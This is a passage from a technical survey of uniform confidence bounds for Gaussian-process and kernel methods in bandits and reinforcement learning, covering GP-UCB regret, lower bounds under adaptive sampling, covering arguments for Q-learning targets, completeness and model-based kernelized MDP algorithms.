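The resulting regret is of order n^((ν+2d)/(2ν+2d)). With ν = 5/2, this is n^0.72 for two variables and n^0.85 for six, compared with n^0.79 and n^1.05 for constant λ. Because λ depends on n, if the run length is not known in advance, the agent has to restart with a larger λ each time n doubles.

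Wang and Zhang (2026), in *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism*, prove a limit on this approach. If the uniform bound holds with some room to spare and w and λ do not grow too fast, there is a function on which GP-UCB with a Matérn kernel has expected regret of at least order

n^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)) (λ²w²)^(ν/(2ν+d)).

Substituting the λ used by Whitehouse and colleagues gives the exponent (ν+2d)/(2ν+2d), the same exponent as in their upper bound. So with this λ, a sharper proof could improve only logarithmic factors.

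### The open problem

In 2021, the √Γ_n term seemed likely to be an artifact of the proof that made the width larger than necessary. Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi asked how fast the width has to grow when the agent chooses its points adaptively, and expected that a term of order d log n could replace √Γ_n. Several algorithms already achieved regret of order √(nΓ_n) by partitioning the domain or by collecting data in stages, so that the narrower width for independent data applied within each stage. A tighter bound for adaptive data might have given plain GP-UCB the same guarantee.

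Settling the question required a kernel whose information gain Γ_n grows like a power of n. For linear models, Γ_n is only of order d log n, so the two widths have nearly the same order.

Lattimore (2023), in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates*, answered a continuous-time version. A statistician has to estimate a coefficient that is either 0 or 1. If it is 0, all other coefficients are also 0 and the observations are pure noise. If it is 1, the others are random. Each input has a fixed part b and an adaptive part a, which multiplies the coefficient in question. The value of a is chosen so that the model with coefficient 1, using its current estimates of the other coefficients, predicts a response of zero, as the pure-noise model does.

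In continuous time, the data then contain no information about which model is true, so each model's probability stays at exactly one half and no estimator can do better than guessing ½. But the standard deviation that the formula gives for the coefficient keeps shrinking as if the data were informative, so the error measured in standard deviations grows. For a kernel with a linear part and a Fourier part, the mean squared error in these units grows as fast as Γ_n, up to logarithmic factors.

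Lattimore's proof did not cover observations made at discrete times, it required a domain that widened as n grew, and its coefficient did not equal the function's value at any point. Simulations suggested that discrete time would not change the result. In a two-dimensional example with 100,000 observations, estimates of the coefficient clustered around 1, although its true value was 0.

### The 2026 resolution

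In November 2026, Hu and Simchi-Levi, in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, closed all three gaps. Their inputs are pairs (a, b) with a between −1 and 1 and b between 0 and 2π, and their kernel adds a linear part to a periodic one:

k((a, b), (a′, b′)) = aa′ + Σ_l α_l cos(l(b − b′)), with α_l proportional to l^(−2s).

The sum runs over l = 1, 2, 3, …, and the smoothness s can be any number above ½. The information gain is of order (n/λ²)^(1/(2s)). The true function is f(a, b) = −Ba, which has norm exactly B and no periodic part, and the noise is Gaussian.

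The design chooses values of a that distort the estimated coefficient of a. The coordinate b follows a fixed schedule, cycling 20 times through about n/20 equally spaced points in the same order. Before each observation, the design fits the periodic part to the past noise, correcting for earlier choices of a, and sets the next a to a small negative multiple of the predicted value at the next b. The multiple is small so that a stays within the fixed domain. After the regression accounts for the periodic part, the remaining noise is correlated with a, and this correlation appears in the fit as a linear effect.

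Hu and Simchi-Levi measure the error at the point (1, 0), which they fix before any data arrive. For large enough n, with probability at least 6/11,

|f(1, 0) − μ_n(1, 0)| / σ_n(1, 0) ≥ c ( B + (R/λ)√Γ_n ),

where c depends only on s. The figure 6/11 comes from five events that could spoil the argument, each with probability at most 1/11. When they all fail to occur, σ_n(1, 0) stays between 0.3 and 1.7 and the error grows like n^(1/(4s)), so a larger data set with this kind of design gives a worse estimate at that point.

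Any predetermined width that holds with probability at least one half must therefore be at least of order B + (R/λ)√Γ_n. The self-normalised bound has this order, so it is optimal up to a constant for this kernel, and no general proof can replace √Γ_n with a logarithm. Because the lower bound concerns a single point, the extra width comes from adaptive sampling rather than from covering infinitely many points.

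The theorem describes growth for very large n. With s = λ = 1, the proof's constants require about 10¹² observations, and the guaranteed error at that size is less than a fiftieth of the self-normalised width. Lattimore's simulations used a similar linear-plus-Fourier kernel and show a clear effect with only 1,000 observations.

### Kernels and agents the result does not cover

The proof depends on the linear part of the kernel, where the design puts the error. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave open whether a Matérn or squared-exponential kernel alone requires a width of order √Γ_n. The answer could change the width by only a power of log n for squared-exponential kernels, but by a much larger factor, a power of n, for Matérn kernels.

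The design also differs from a learning agent in that it computes the past noise exactly, which requires knowing f, and chooses points to mislead the regression. GP-UCB chooses points with the highest upper confidence bound, and a proof tailored to those choices might still justify a narrower width. Wang and Zhang's lower bound limits how much such a proof could help GP-UCB with λ held constant. With ν = 5/2 and two variables, GP-UCB with the self-normalised width has regret of at least order n^0.74 for some function, so a better analysis could lower the known upper bound of n^0.79 only slightly. To reach the optimal n^0.64, the algorithm itself would have to use a narrower width.

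## What changes when the training targets are themselves value estimates?

The frequentist bounds above do not apply directly to Bellman targets, because each target contains an estimate of the next state's value that the agent fitted to the same episodes. A proof for Q-learning therefore has to bound how far each fitted function is from the mean of its targets, and then how far that mean is from Q*.

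Suppose a task has H steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and no discounting. After n episodes the agent has n transitions for each step, and it fits one GP per step, starting from the last step. Let μ_h and σ_h be the posterior mean and standard deviation at step h. The targets at step h are y = r + V̂(s′), where V̂(s′) is the largest value of μ_{h+1}(s′, a′) over actions a′, clipped to the range of possible values.

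### Three sources of error in a target

Bloor and colleagues split the error of a target at z = (s, a) into three parts:

y − Q*_h(z) = [ r − r̄_h(z) ] + [ V̂(s′) − E V̂(s′) ] + E[ V̂(s′) − V*(s′) ].

The expectations are over the next states that can follow z. The first bracket is reward noise and the second is next-state noise, both drawn afresh in each transition. The last term is the error of the next estimate, and targets with similar next states share it.

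More data at step h does not average out this shared error. Suppose μ_{h+1} is 0.1 too high everywhere, and the agent observes 100 targets at one point with noise variance 0.01. The posterior standard deviation there falls to 0.01, but the estimate stays about 0.1, or ten standard deviations, too high. Increasing each target's noise variance does not help, because the regression still treats the errors as independent. Bloor and colleagues therefore set the variances from the independent errors only and leave the shared error as a bias, which disappears as μ_{h+1} approaches Q*_{h+1}.

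The direction of the bias depends on whether Q* is treated as fixed or random. If Q* is fixed, the maximum of its estimate tends to be too high, as shown earlier. In the Bayesian view, Q*_{h+1} is a random function with mean μ_{h+1}. The expected maximum of a random function is at least the maximum of its mean, so targets computed from μ_{h+1} are slightly too low on average.

### Why the next estimate cannot count as a fixed function

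For any function g of state and action, let V_g(s′) be its clipped maximum over actions, and define the Bellman backup

(T_h g)(z) = r̄_h(z) + E[ V_g(s′) ].

If g is fixed in advance, the targets r + V_g(s′) have mean (T_h g)(z), and the shared error is no longer part of the noise. The regression at step h thus estimates T_h μ_{h+1}, and the earlier bounds would apply if μ_{h+1} were fixed in advance.

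But μ_{h+1} depends on the data. The next states at step h are also the states where the agent collects its data for step h+1, so μ_{h+1} can take unusual values at those states. In an extreme case, V̂ might equal 1 very close to each observed next state and 0 everywhere else. Its average over the observed next states would be 1, but its expected value at a new next state would be almost 0. The next-state noise would be close to 1 in every target.

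An agent could avoid this problem by using fresh data for each step. It would fit the value estimate for the last step to one batch of episodes, then collect a new batch to fit the estimate for the step before, and so on. Each estimate would then be finished before the agent collected the transitions that use it. In a 20-step task, however, each regression would use only a twentieth of the episodes, which is a serious drawback when each episode is a laboratory experiment.

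### Covering the candidate value functions

Bloor and colleagues use all the data in every regression and prove a bound for every function that μ_{h+1} could be. The proof resembles the earlier grid argument, with functions in place of points. It starts with the ball of functions in the RKHS with norm at most R. The distance between two functions is the supremum norm of their difference, which is the largest gap between their values at any state-action pair. Every function in the ball lies within τ_n of one of finitely many functions, called centers. Let N_n(R) be the logarithm of the smallest number of centers needed.

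The centers do not depend on the data, so for each center g the targets have mean exactly T_h g. Their noise lies in an interval of length H − h + 1, so by Hoeffding's lemma it is sub-Gaussian with scale at most (H − h + 1)/2. The self-normalised bound therefore applies with T_h g as the unknown function.

The proof then takes a union bound over centers, steps and rounds, giving each combination a failure probability of δ/(2Hn² e^(N_n(R))), which sum to less than δ. The self-normalised bound already covers all rounds for a single function, but the set of centers changes with n, so each round needs its own share of δ.

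Finally, the proof moves from the centers to μ_{h+1}. If μ_{h+1} is in the ball, some center is within τ_n of it. Maximising over actions and clipping cannot increase this distance, so the two value functions differ by at most τ_n in every state. Switching from the center to μ_{h+1} changes the noise in each target by at most 2τ_n, with at most τ_n from the value at the observed next state and at most τ_n from the expected value.

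With probability at least 1 − δ, it follows that for all steps, all n and all z,

|μ_h(z) − (T_h μ_{h+1})(z)| ≤ w_h σ_h(z), with

w_h = B + 2τ_n √(n/λ_min) + ς √( Γ_n + 2N_n(R) + 2 log(2Hn²/δ) ).

Here B bounds the RKHS norm of every backup T_h g, λ_min is the smallest noise variance the agent assigns to a target, and ς is the largest ratio of a target's actual noise scale to its assigned standard deviation. The agent must assign each variance before it sees the transition's outcome. Apart from the shares for steps and rounds, the cover adds two things to the self-normalised width: the discretisation term 2τ_n√(n/λ_min), and 2N_n(R) inside the noise term.

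### Choosing the resolution

The discretisation term contains √n because the width is measured in posterior standard deviations, which shrink as data accumulate. An error of 2τ_n in every target can move the estimate by 2τ_n. Where the data are densest, σ_h is about √(λ_min/n), so this shift is about 2τ_n√(n/λ_min) standard deviations. With λ_min = 0.01 and τ_n fixed at 0.001, the term is 0.2 after 100 episodes and 2 after 10,000. With a fixed cover, the term would grow without limit, so τ_n has to shrink as n grows.

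Refining the cover of functions increases w² far more than refining the grid of points, which increases it only logarithmically. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν in d variables, the log covering number N_n(R) is of order (R/τ_n)^(2d/(2ν+d)). With ν = 5/2, a cover ten times finer multiplies N_n(R) by 3.7 for two variables and by 12 for six. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) contrast this with linear models, where the log covering number grows only logarithmically as the resolution gets finer. With a kernel, a finer cover adds less error to the targets but inflates the width.

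Bloor and colleagues balance the discretisation and covering terms by using the known growth rate of Γ_n to choose τ_n of order √(Γ_n/n). For ν = 5/2 and two variables, τ_n then falls like n^(−0.36). Both terms are of order √Γ_n, up to logarithms, so the cover increases the width by constant and logarithmic factors but doesn't change its power of n.

### Carrying the radius backward

The argument requires μ_{h+1} to be in the ball of radius R, so the proof needs a large enough R. At the last step the targets are rewards alone, so there is no next value function to cover. Whenever the error bound holds, w_h also bounds the RKHS norm of μ_h, because the same three terms bound both. The norm of μ_H is therefore at most w_H. Covering the functions for step H−1 with R = w_H gives w_{H−1}, which is then the radius for step H−2, and so on back to the first step.

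The radius R affects the width only through N_n(R), although R could grow very large over many steps. With ν = 5/2 and two variables, doubling R multiplies N_n(R) by 1.5 and the noise term by at most 1.22. The widths at all steps therefore have the same order in n.

### How errors add up over the horizon

It remains to compare μ_h with Q*_h, which equals T_h Q*_{h+1}. By the triangle inequality,

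|μ_h(z) − Q*_h(z)| ≤ |μ_h(z) − (T_h μ_{h+1})(z)| + |(T_h μ_{h+1})(z) − (T_h Q*_{h+1})(z)|.

The first term is at most w_h σ_h(z). In the second, the mean rewards cancel, which leaves the expected difference between two maxima over actions. Suppose two functions f and g of the action differ by at most ε everywhere, and let a maximise f. Then max f = f(a) ≤ g(a) + ε ≤ max g + ε, and the same holds with f and g exchanged. The maxima therefore differ by at most ε, which gives

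|μ_h(z) − Q*_h(z)| ≤ w_h σ_h(z) + E[ max over a′ of |μ_{h+1}(s′, a′) − Q*_{h+1}(s′, a′)| ].

This step again needs a bound that is uniform over actions. If ε_j is the largest value of w_j σ_j over the region of interest, and the next states stay inside that region, applying the inequality repeatedly bounds the error at step h by ε_h + ε_{h+1} + … + ε_H. With twenty steps and one-step errors of 0.01, the error at the first step is at most 0.2. Unlike the Lipschitz constant of Q*, this sum does not grow exponentially with the number of steps, because the error bound holds at every next state, however far apart those states are.

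The error bound no longer has the form |Q* − μ| ≤ wσ, because the band μ_h ± w_h σ_h contains T_h μ_{h+1} but not necessarily Q*_h. An agent may have tried a state-action pair z a thousand times, so that σ_h(z) is tiny, and still have a large error there because it knows little about the states that follow.

The same reasoning works for a discounted task, where the agent refits a single function many times. If each refit is within ε of the backup of the previous fit, the largest error E_k after k refits satisfies E_{k+1} ≤ ε + γE_k. Hence

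E_k ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γ^k E_0.

The accumulated error is at most 5ε for γ = 0.8 and 100ε for γ = 0.99. The proof now needs a single radius R at least as large as the width computed from it. Such an R exists for Matérn kernels because the width grows more slowly than R. One cover is then enough for any number of refits, since the bound holds for every function in the ball at once.

### Completeness

The proof applies the self-normalised bound to T_h g for every center g, so these backups must all have norm at most B. The completeness assumption ensures this by requiring r̄_h + E[V(s′)] to be in the RKHS, with norm at most B, for every value function V in the possible range.

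Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Minimax Regret for Sobolev Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derive completeness from conditions on the task. They assume that the mean reward has norm at most B_r and that the next state has a probability density p(s′ | z) whose norm, as a function of z, is at most B_p for each fixed s′. The expectation E[V(s′)] is the integral of V(s′)p(s′ | ·) over s′, so by the triangle inequality its norm is at most B_p times the integral of |V|. On a unit cube of states, completeness therefore holds with B = B_r + B_p(H − h). V can have kinks and jumps, because the integral averages over them.

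The condition requires noisy dynamics, as *Local Linearity* (Maran, Papini and colleagues, 2024) also points out. If k(z, z) = 1, the density cannot exceed B_p anywhere, so B_p must be at least as large as the peak density. For Gaussian disturbances in three state variables, that peak is about 63 when each has standard deviation 0.1 and about 63,000 when each has standard deviation 0.01. The machine example, whose next state is exactly a, fails completeness. If V is a step function, its backup is discontinuous in a, so the backup lies outside the RKHS of any continuous kernel.

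Completeness applies to V = 0 and to V = 1, so the RKHS must contain the difference between their backups, the constant function 1. The squared-exponential kernel fails this requirement on a cube. Its RKHS there excludes nonzero constants, as well as the nonconstant polynomials ruled out earlier, because the analytic extensions of its functions are also square-integrable. Adding a constant to the kernel solves this particular problem, and Matérn kernels on a cube do not have it.

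It is tempting to assume only that Q* is in the RKHS, since Q* is the function of interest. A two-state task shows how this can fail. State A leads to state B, B leads back to itself, there is only one action, and all mean rewards are zero. The true value is zero at every step. Let the kernel be linear in a single feature that equals 1 at A and 2 at B, so every function in the RKHS has the form (θ, 2θ), and the true value has θ = 0. Suppose noisy rewards leave the last step's estimate with a small θ. Both states lead to B, so the backup is (2θ, 2θ), which is not in the RKHS unless θ = 0. With equal amounts of data in the two states and negligible regularisation, least squares fits the coefficient

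(1 × 2θ + 2 × 2θ)/(1² + 2²) = 1.2θ.

The error grows by 20% per step, a factor of 38 over 20 steps and about 9,100 over 50.

Another algorithm could easily solve this task, but changing the algorithm is not enough in general. Bloor and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Weisz and colleagues that the amount of data needed is no longer polynomial without completeness. In *On Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2020) cite a similar 2019 result for regret that is polynomial in the number of steps.

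### Kernel optimistic value iteration

Bloor and colleagues adapt an approach developed by Yang and colleagues, whose algorithm, kernel optimistic value iteration, applies the GP-UCB rule at every step, choosing the action that maximises μ_h + wσ_h. The algorithm also uses this sum, clipped to the possible range, as its value estimate. If the one-step bound holds, working backward from the last step shows that these optimistic values are never below Q*. The regret over n episodes, which is the total shortfall from the best policy's expected reward, is then of order wH√(nΓ_n).

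Optimism makes the cover larger because it adds wσ_{h+1} to the next value function. The proof then has to cover every posterior standard deviation that n data points could produce and every width up to w. A larger w enlarges this class of functions, which in turn requires a larger w, so w has to satisfy an inequality in which it appears on both sides. With a single step there is no next value function, and w reduces to order √Γ_n.

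For the squared-exponential kernel, the inequality has a solution that gives regret of order H²√n (log n)^(1+1.5d). Yang and colleagues attribute a factor of (log n)^(d/2) to the cover. The cover increases the bound much more for Matérn kernels. Even under the most favourable assumption on the kernel's eigenfunctions, their formula gives sublinear regret only when ν exceeds about 7.6 for two variables and about 27 for six. With two variables and the common choice ν = 5/2, the formula gives a width of order n⁴.

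Later papers cite a better Matérn rate for the algorithm. Maran and colleagues give it as n^((ν+3d/2)/(2ν+d)), which is sublinear when ν > d/2. The general regret bound yields that rate if the log covering number grows no faster than Γ_n, but the original formula uses a much larger covering bound.

No cover is needed under the stronger assumption that all the optimistic value functions lie in an RKHS with a common norm bound. Chowdhury and Oliveira made this assumption in 2023, and it reduces the width to order √Γ_n. Vakili, in a 2024 statement of the open problem, calls the assumption unrealistic. For many kernels, a single kink in a value function violates it.

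### Domain partitioning and a gap in its proof

Vakili and Olkhovskaya (2023), in *Kernelized Reinforcement Learning with Order Optimal Regret Bounds*, tried to reduce both Γ_n and the cover by splitting the domain into cubes. For a Matérn kernel, their algorithm halves a cube along every side once it holds about ρ^(−2ν) observations, where ρ is the cube's side length. It fits a separate GP to the data in each cube, so the information gain within a cube is of order log n. They concluded that a width of order H√(log(nH/δ)) is enough and that the regret is of order H² n^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)), up to logarithms. This would match the best possible rate for bandits, which are tasks with one state and one step.

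Maran and colleagues found a gap in the proof, which covers the next value functions only on a single cube. The state-action pair z of a transition lies in that cube, but its next state s′ can be anywhere, and the target uses the value there. In a task with finitely many states, the same shortcut would mean covering the value of one state at a time, a step that is known to be invalid and would make the optimal regret bound trivial to prove. Pavlovic and colleagues, including Vakili, accept that the stated regret bound does not follow because of this gap. Bloor and colleagues still cite the bound as order-optimal, but their own theorem does not rely on it because they cover value functions over the whole domain.

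Maran and colleagues also partition the domain, but they pay for a full cover. They fit a polynomial in each of M cubes with side ε, so M is about ε^(−d). For a fixed next value function, noise would contribute about √(Mn) to the regret. The polynomials' approximation error contributes about nε^ν, and balancing the two would give the bandit rate. But the next value function has a number of coefficients proportional to M, so its log covering number is also of order M. This multiplies the width by √M and raises the noise contribution to M√n. Balancing M√n against nε^ν gives regret of order

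n^((ν+2d)/(2ν+2d)),

which is sublinear for every ν > 0. Pavlovic and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the algorithm can run in time polynomial in n.

### The best possible regret for Sobolev kernels

Maran and colleagues saw two possibilities. If every proof has to pay for the cover, their own rate might be the best possible. If a better proof can avoid the cost, the bandit rate might be achievable. Hu and Simchi-Levi ruled out both for Sobolev kernels, a family that includes the Matérn kernels. With d_S state variables and d_A action variables, they proved that the best worst-case regret has order n^max(e_A, e_B), up to logarithms, where

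e_A = (ν + d_A)/(2ν + d_A)

e_B = (ν + d_A + 3d_S/2)/(2ν + d_A + 2d_S).

The exponent e_A is the bandit exponent for the action variables alone, and it reflects how hard it is to find a good action in one state. The exponent e_B reflects how hard it is to learn which actions are good across many states, and it is larger than e_A when d_A < 2ν. The table compares the exponents of n for ν = 5/2.

| State and action variables | Optimistic value iteration, as later credited | Maran and colleagues | Domain partitioning, proof incomplete | Best possible |
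|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 4 and 2 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 4 and 6 | 1.17 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The best possible exponent is always below the full-domain bandit exponent, because an agent chooses its actions but not its later states. Under Hu and Simchi-Levi's assumptions, the transition density is at most B_p, so after the first step, any set of states with volume v has probability at most B_p v under any policy. Large errors in a small set of states therefore add little to the regret. Large errors in a small set of actions can add much more, because that set may contain the best action.

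Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate Q-functions, all from a ball of fixed radius and consistent with the data. The proof still has to hold for every candidate, but it replaces the single cover with chaining over finer and finer covers, which also removed L_f from the grid argument. The covering term is then the integral of √N(τ) over all resolutions τ, where N(τ) is the log covering number. For a Matérn kernel, √N(τ) grows like τ^(−d/(2ν+d)). Because d/(2ν+d) < 1, the integral is finite and the term does not grow with n. Chaining could also reduce the covering term in Bloor and colleagues' width, but the self-normalised bound would still keep the width at order √Γ_n.

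Low regret does not imply a small uniform error. The best possible regret rate depends on large errors in small sets of states being harmless on average, but a uniform bound must also hold in those states.

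## Can the value bound be derived from a model of the rewards and dynamics?

When an agent fits the Q-function directly, its training targets contain its own earlier errors. It can avoid such targets by fitting GPs to the rewards and next states, which it observes, and computing the Q-function of the resulting model. The earlier uniform bounds apply to these GPs without requiring completeness or a cover of value functions. But the value function has to be smooth, because otherwise a small error in a predicted next state can cause a large error in value.

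Suppose s′ = f(s, a) + noise, where the noise has mean zero and a known distribution. The state has m coordinates, and the agent fits one GP to each coordinate of f and another to the mean reward r̄. If the bound for each coordinate fails with probability at most δ/m, all m bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, ‖f(z) − μ_n(z)‖ ≤ w‖σ_n(z)‖, where μ_n and σ_n are now vectors with one entry per coordinate.

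### From model error to value error

Take a task with H steps and no discounting. Let r̂ and f̂ be the learned reward and dynamics, Q̂ and V̂ the optimal values in the learned model, and Ê the expectation over that model's next states. Adding and subtracting Ê V*(s′) gives

Q̂_h(z) − Q*_h(z) = [ r̂(z) − r̄(z) ] + [ Ê V*(s′) − E V*(s′) ] + Ê[ V̂(s′) − V*(s′) ].

The first bracket is the reward error. For the second, give both models the same noise, so that their next states differ by exactly f̂(z) − f(z). The bracket is then at most L_{h+1}‖f̂(z) − f(z)‖, where L_{h+1} is the Lipschitz constant of V* at the next step. The last term is at most the largest error in Q̂_{h+1}. If the reward error is at most ε_r and the next-state error at most ε_f throughout a region that the learned model never leaves, repeating the argument gives

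|Q̂_h(z) − Q*_h(z)| ≤ (H − h + 1) ε_r + (L_{h+1} + … + L_H) ε_f.

Reward errors add up. An error in the next state displaces the rest of the path, and unstable dynamics can amplify the displacement at every step. With 20 steps, exact rewards, ε_f = 0.001 and L_r = 1, the bound at the first step is 0.19 if the dynamics preserve the distance between nearby states (L_p = 1), but 13.3 if L_p = 1.5. A bound of 13.3 is nearly useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1, since values then cannot exceed 20. Gaussian noise in the dynamics with standard deviation 0.1 would limit the bound to 0.76 in either case, because it smooths the expected next value.

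In the discounted machine example, V* has slope 1 and γ is 0.8. Suppose the model predicts each next setting 0.01 too high. Solving the Bellman equation with this model gives V̂(s) = s + 0.84, so every value is 0.04 too high. This error equals the discounted form of the bound, γLε_f/(1 − γ).

The machine example also shows an advantage of using a model. The machine fails completeness because its next state has no noise, but its dynamics, f(s, a) = a, are perfectly smooth. The swimmer example shows a disadvantage. Its dynamics, s + a, are equally smooth, but V* jumps from 0.9 to 1 at s = 0.9, so a model that predicts a next state of 0.8999 instead of 0.9 gets the next state's value wrong by 0.1.

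### Kernelised decision processes

*Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2018) turns this approach into a learning algorithm called GP-UCRL. At the start of each episode, the algorithm searches all models that satisfy the current error bounds, finds the model and policy with the highest value, and follows that policy for the whole episode.

Their proof splits the value error the other way round. It applies the model error to V̂ and takes the remaining expectation over the true next states, so the errors add up along the path the agent follows. This requires a Lipschitz constant for the value function of the learned model, so GP-UCRL discards every model whose constant exceeds a known limit L. The Lipschitz condition compares next-state distributions only by their means. If V were s², for example, two distributions with the same mean but different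 variances would give different expected values of V. As they note, the condition therefore essentially requires the agent to know the noise distribution around the mean.

They analyse two settings. In the frequentist setting, r̄ and f are fixed functions with bounded RKHS norms, and the proof needs no grid. It treats the coordinate index i as an extra input, so f becomes a single function of (s, a, i) and one self-normalised bound covers all m outputs. The drawback is that T steps now count as mT observations in the information gain.

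In the Bayesian setting, r̄ and f are draws from GP priors, and the proof uses separate grids for states and actions. Let the states and actions fill unit cubes with m and n coordinates, and let the constants a and b limit the slopes as in the GP-UCB proof. A union bound over m outputs and m + n inputs shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ/6, no partial derivative of f exceeds

L_f = b√(log(6m(m + n)a/δ)).

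At episode l, the state grid has 2ml²L_f points per side and the action grid has 2nl²L_f. The coordinate differences between a state and its nearest grid point then add up to at most 1/(2l²L_f), and the same holds for actions. Each output of f therefore changes by at most 1/l² between z and its nearest grid point [z]. Let S_l and A_l be the numbers of points in the two grids. A union bound over grid points, outputs and episodes uses another δ/6 and gives, for all z and l,

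‖f(z) − μ([z])‖ ≤ w‖σ([z])‖ + √m/l², with w² = 2 log(S_l A_l m π² l²/δ).

With four state and two action variables, a = b = 1 and δ = 0.1, w is 13.2 at episode 100. The union bound over the four outputs adds little to w, which would be 13.1 without the factor m inside the logarithm. As in GP-UCB, the bound uses the mean and standard deviation at the grid point, so a bound centered on μ(z) also needs the continuity terms.

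### The cost of updating once per episode

GP-UCRL keeps its model fixed during an episode, so its standard deviations don't reflect the episode's earlier steps, but the usual information-gain argument requires standard deviations updated after every step. If the kernel is at most 1, each observation reduces the variance at any point by at most a factor of 1 + 1/λ, where λ is the noise variance in the GP formulas. In the frequentist setting λ is a free parameter, and Chowdhury and Gopalan set it to H for the rewards. The variance then falls over an episode by a factor of at most (1 + 1/H)^(H−1), which is less than e.

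In the Bayesian setting, λ must be the true noise variance. In general, the ratio of standard deviations is at most e^(Γ/2), where Γ is the largest log-determinant for one episode's observations, and this factor multiplies the regret bound. In the earlier unit-square example, 100 evenly spread observations have a log-determinant of about 62, which gives a factor of about 3 × 10¹³.

For short episodes, the frequentist regret after T steps is of order (Γ_T + LΓ_{mT})√T up to logarithms, where Γ_T is the information gain for the reward kernel and Γ_{mT} is the information gain for the dynamics kernel. If the dynamics are linear and the rewards quadratic, linear and quadratic kernels contain the true model and both information gains grow only logarithmically. The regret is then of order √T, with a factor quadratic in the numbers of state and action variables. For Matérn kernels, the bound has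 the same weakness as GP-UCB with the self-normalised width.

GP-UCRL is hard to compute for two reasons. Inverting the kernel matrix takes time cubic in the number of observations, and searching over all plausible models is intractable in general. *On Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2019) addresses the first problem by replacing the kernel with a finite set of features, and obtains similar guarantees. The approximation widens the band, since the norm bound B becomes B(1 + 1/√(1 − ε)) for approximation accuracy ε, which is more than 2B. Posterior sampling avoids the search over models. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one model from the posterior, computes its optimal policy and follows it.

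### Passing a Gaussian process through a value function

Bayrooti, Prorok and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, study posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, for tasks with deterministic dynamics. They model the reward and all coordinates of the next state as one GP with correlated outputs. The Bellman equation is then

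Q*_h(z) = r(z) + V*_{h+1}(f(z)).

Although f is a GP, V*_{h+1}(f(z)) is generally not one, because only linear operations are guaranteed to keep a Gaussian variable Gaussian. V* is usually nonlinear and also depends on f through later steps. For example, if f(z) is standard Gaussian and v(s) = s², then v(f(z)) is never negative, and it exceeds its mean by three standard deviations with probability 2.2%, compared with 0.13% for a Gaussian. Its mean is 1, while v at the mean next state is 0. The mean and standard deviation of the value therefore do not give valid Gaussian tail bounds.

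Their Theorem 1 bounds f first and passes that bound through v. Assume that v is twice differentiable, with a gradient of length at most u_G and a Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of operator norm at most u_H. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every z,

|v(f(z)) − v(μ_n(z))| ≤ u_G w‖σ_n(z)‖ + ½ u_H w²‖σ_n(z)‖²,

where w is the uniform width for one output at failure probability δ/m. To prove this, let e = f(z) − μ_n(z). Taylor's theorem gives

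v(μ_n(z) + e) = v(μ_n(z)) + ∇v(μ_n(z))·e + ½ eᵀ∇²v(ξ)e

for some ξ between μ_n(z) and f(z). The linear term is at most u_G‖e‖ and the quadratic term at most ½u_H‖e‖². On the event that the uniform bound holds for every output, ‖e‖ ≤ w‖σ_n(z)‖.

The only random event in this proof concerns f, so the theorem holds simultaneously for every v with these derivative bounds, including value functions computed from the same data. The analysis of direct Q-learning needed a cover of value functions to achieve this.

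The Hessian term is unnecessary in the theorem as stated. If the gradient norm is at most u_G everywhere between μ_n(z) and f(z), the mean value theorem gives |v(f(z)) − v(μ_n(z))| ≤ u_G‖e‖. With u_G = 1, u_H = 10 and ‖e‖ ≤ 0.1, the published bound is 0.15 and the simpler one is 0.10. The simpler bound also allows v to have kinks. The Hessian term would help if u_G were replaced with the slope of v at the predicted state μ_n(z). Near a peak of v, that slope is close to zero, so the bound with the Hessian term is the smaller one.

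Bayrooti and colleagues take a uniform bound with width w of order √(log(n/δ)) from Srinivas and colleagues, who prove it only for finite domains. On a continuous domain, w must again include the grid size, and the bound must again include the continuity terms.

Over K episodes of H steps, they obtain regret of order √(KHΓ), up to logarithms, where Γ is the information gain for KH steps. They analyze the outputs jointly, so correlated outputs do not count as separate information. The rate omits the dependence on u_G and u_H, and u_G, a Lipschitz constant of the value function, can grow exponentially with H. They describe the guarantee, which holds with high probability, as uniform over problem instances. But they assume that the rewards and dynamics are drawn from the GP prior, so the probability includes that draw.

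### Keeping the states in a ball

A finite grid requires a bounded domain, but Gaussian noise can move the state any distance. Over an unbounded domain, the largest value of a GP draw is usually infinite. The information gain also grows in proportion to T for squared-exponential and Matérn kernels, since T points far enough apart are nearly independent. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) points out that the bounded state space in Chowdhury and Gopalan's Bayesian analysis is incompatible with its assumptions of Gaussian noise and a GP prior.

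They assume that the reward function is known and bounded, that actions lie in a ball, and that each coordinate of f is an independent draw from a GP with kernel k. The kernel has to satisfy two conditions for some constants C, A and 0 < α ≤ 1:

k(z, z) ≤ C and |k(z, z′) − k(z, z″)| ≤ A‖z′ − z″‖^α.

Squared-exponential and Matérn kernels satisfy both. The slope condition in the GP-UCB proof is stricter and excludes Matérn kernels with ν ≤ 2.

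The proof follows the state from step to step. The first state is Gaussian noise, so with high probability it lies in a ball of some radius R₁. If a state lies within R_h, the next one is at most the largest value of ‖f‖ over that ball, plus noise. With d state and action variables in total, the expected maximum of ‖f‖ is at most

42 √( Cd log(5 + 5R_h^α A/C)/α ).

Because this depends on R_h only through the square root of a logarithm, the radii quickly level off. With d = 4 and C = A = α = 1, inserting a radius of 10 gives 168, and repeating the step gives 218, then 222, and never reaches 223. The Borell–TIS inequality bounds deviations from the expected maximum, and a union bound covers all T steps. For large enough T, every state therefore lies within a radius of order √(d log T) with probability at least 1 − 2/T. This holds for any algorithm, because the maximum over the ball covers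 whatever states and actions the algorithm produces.

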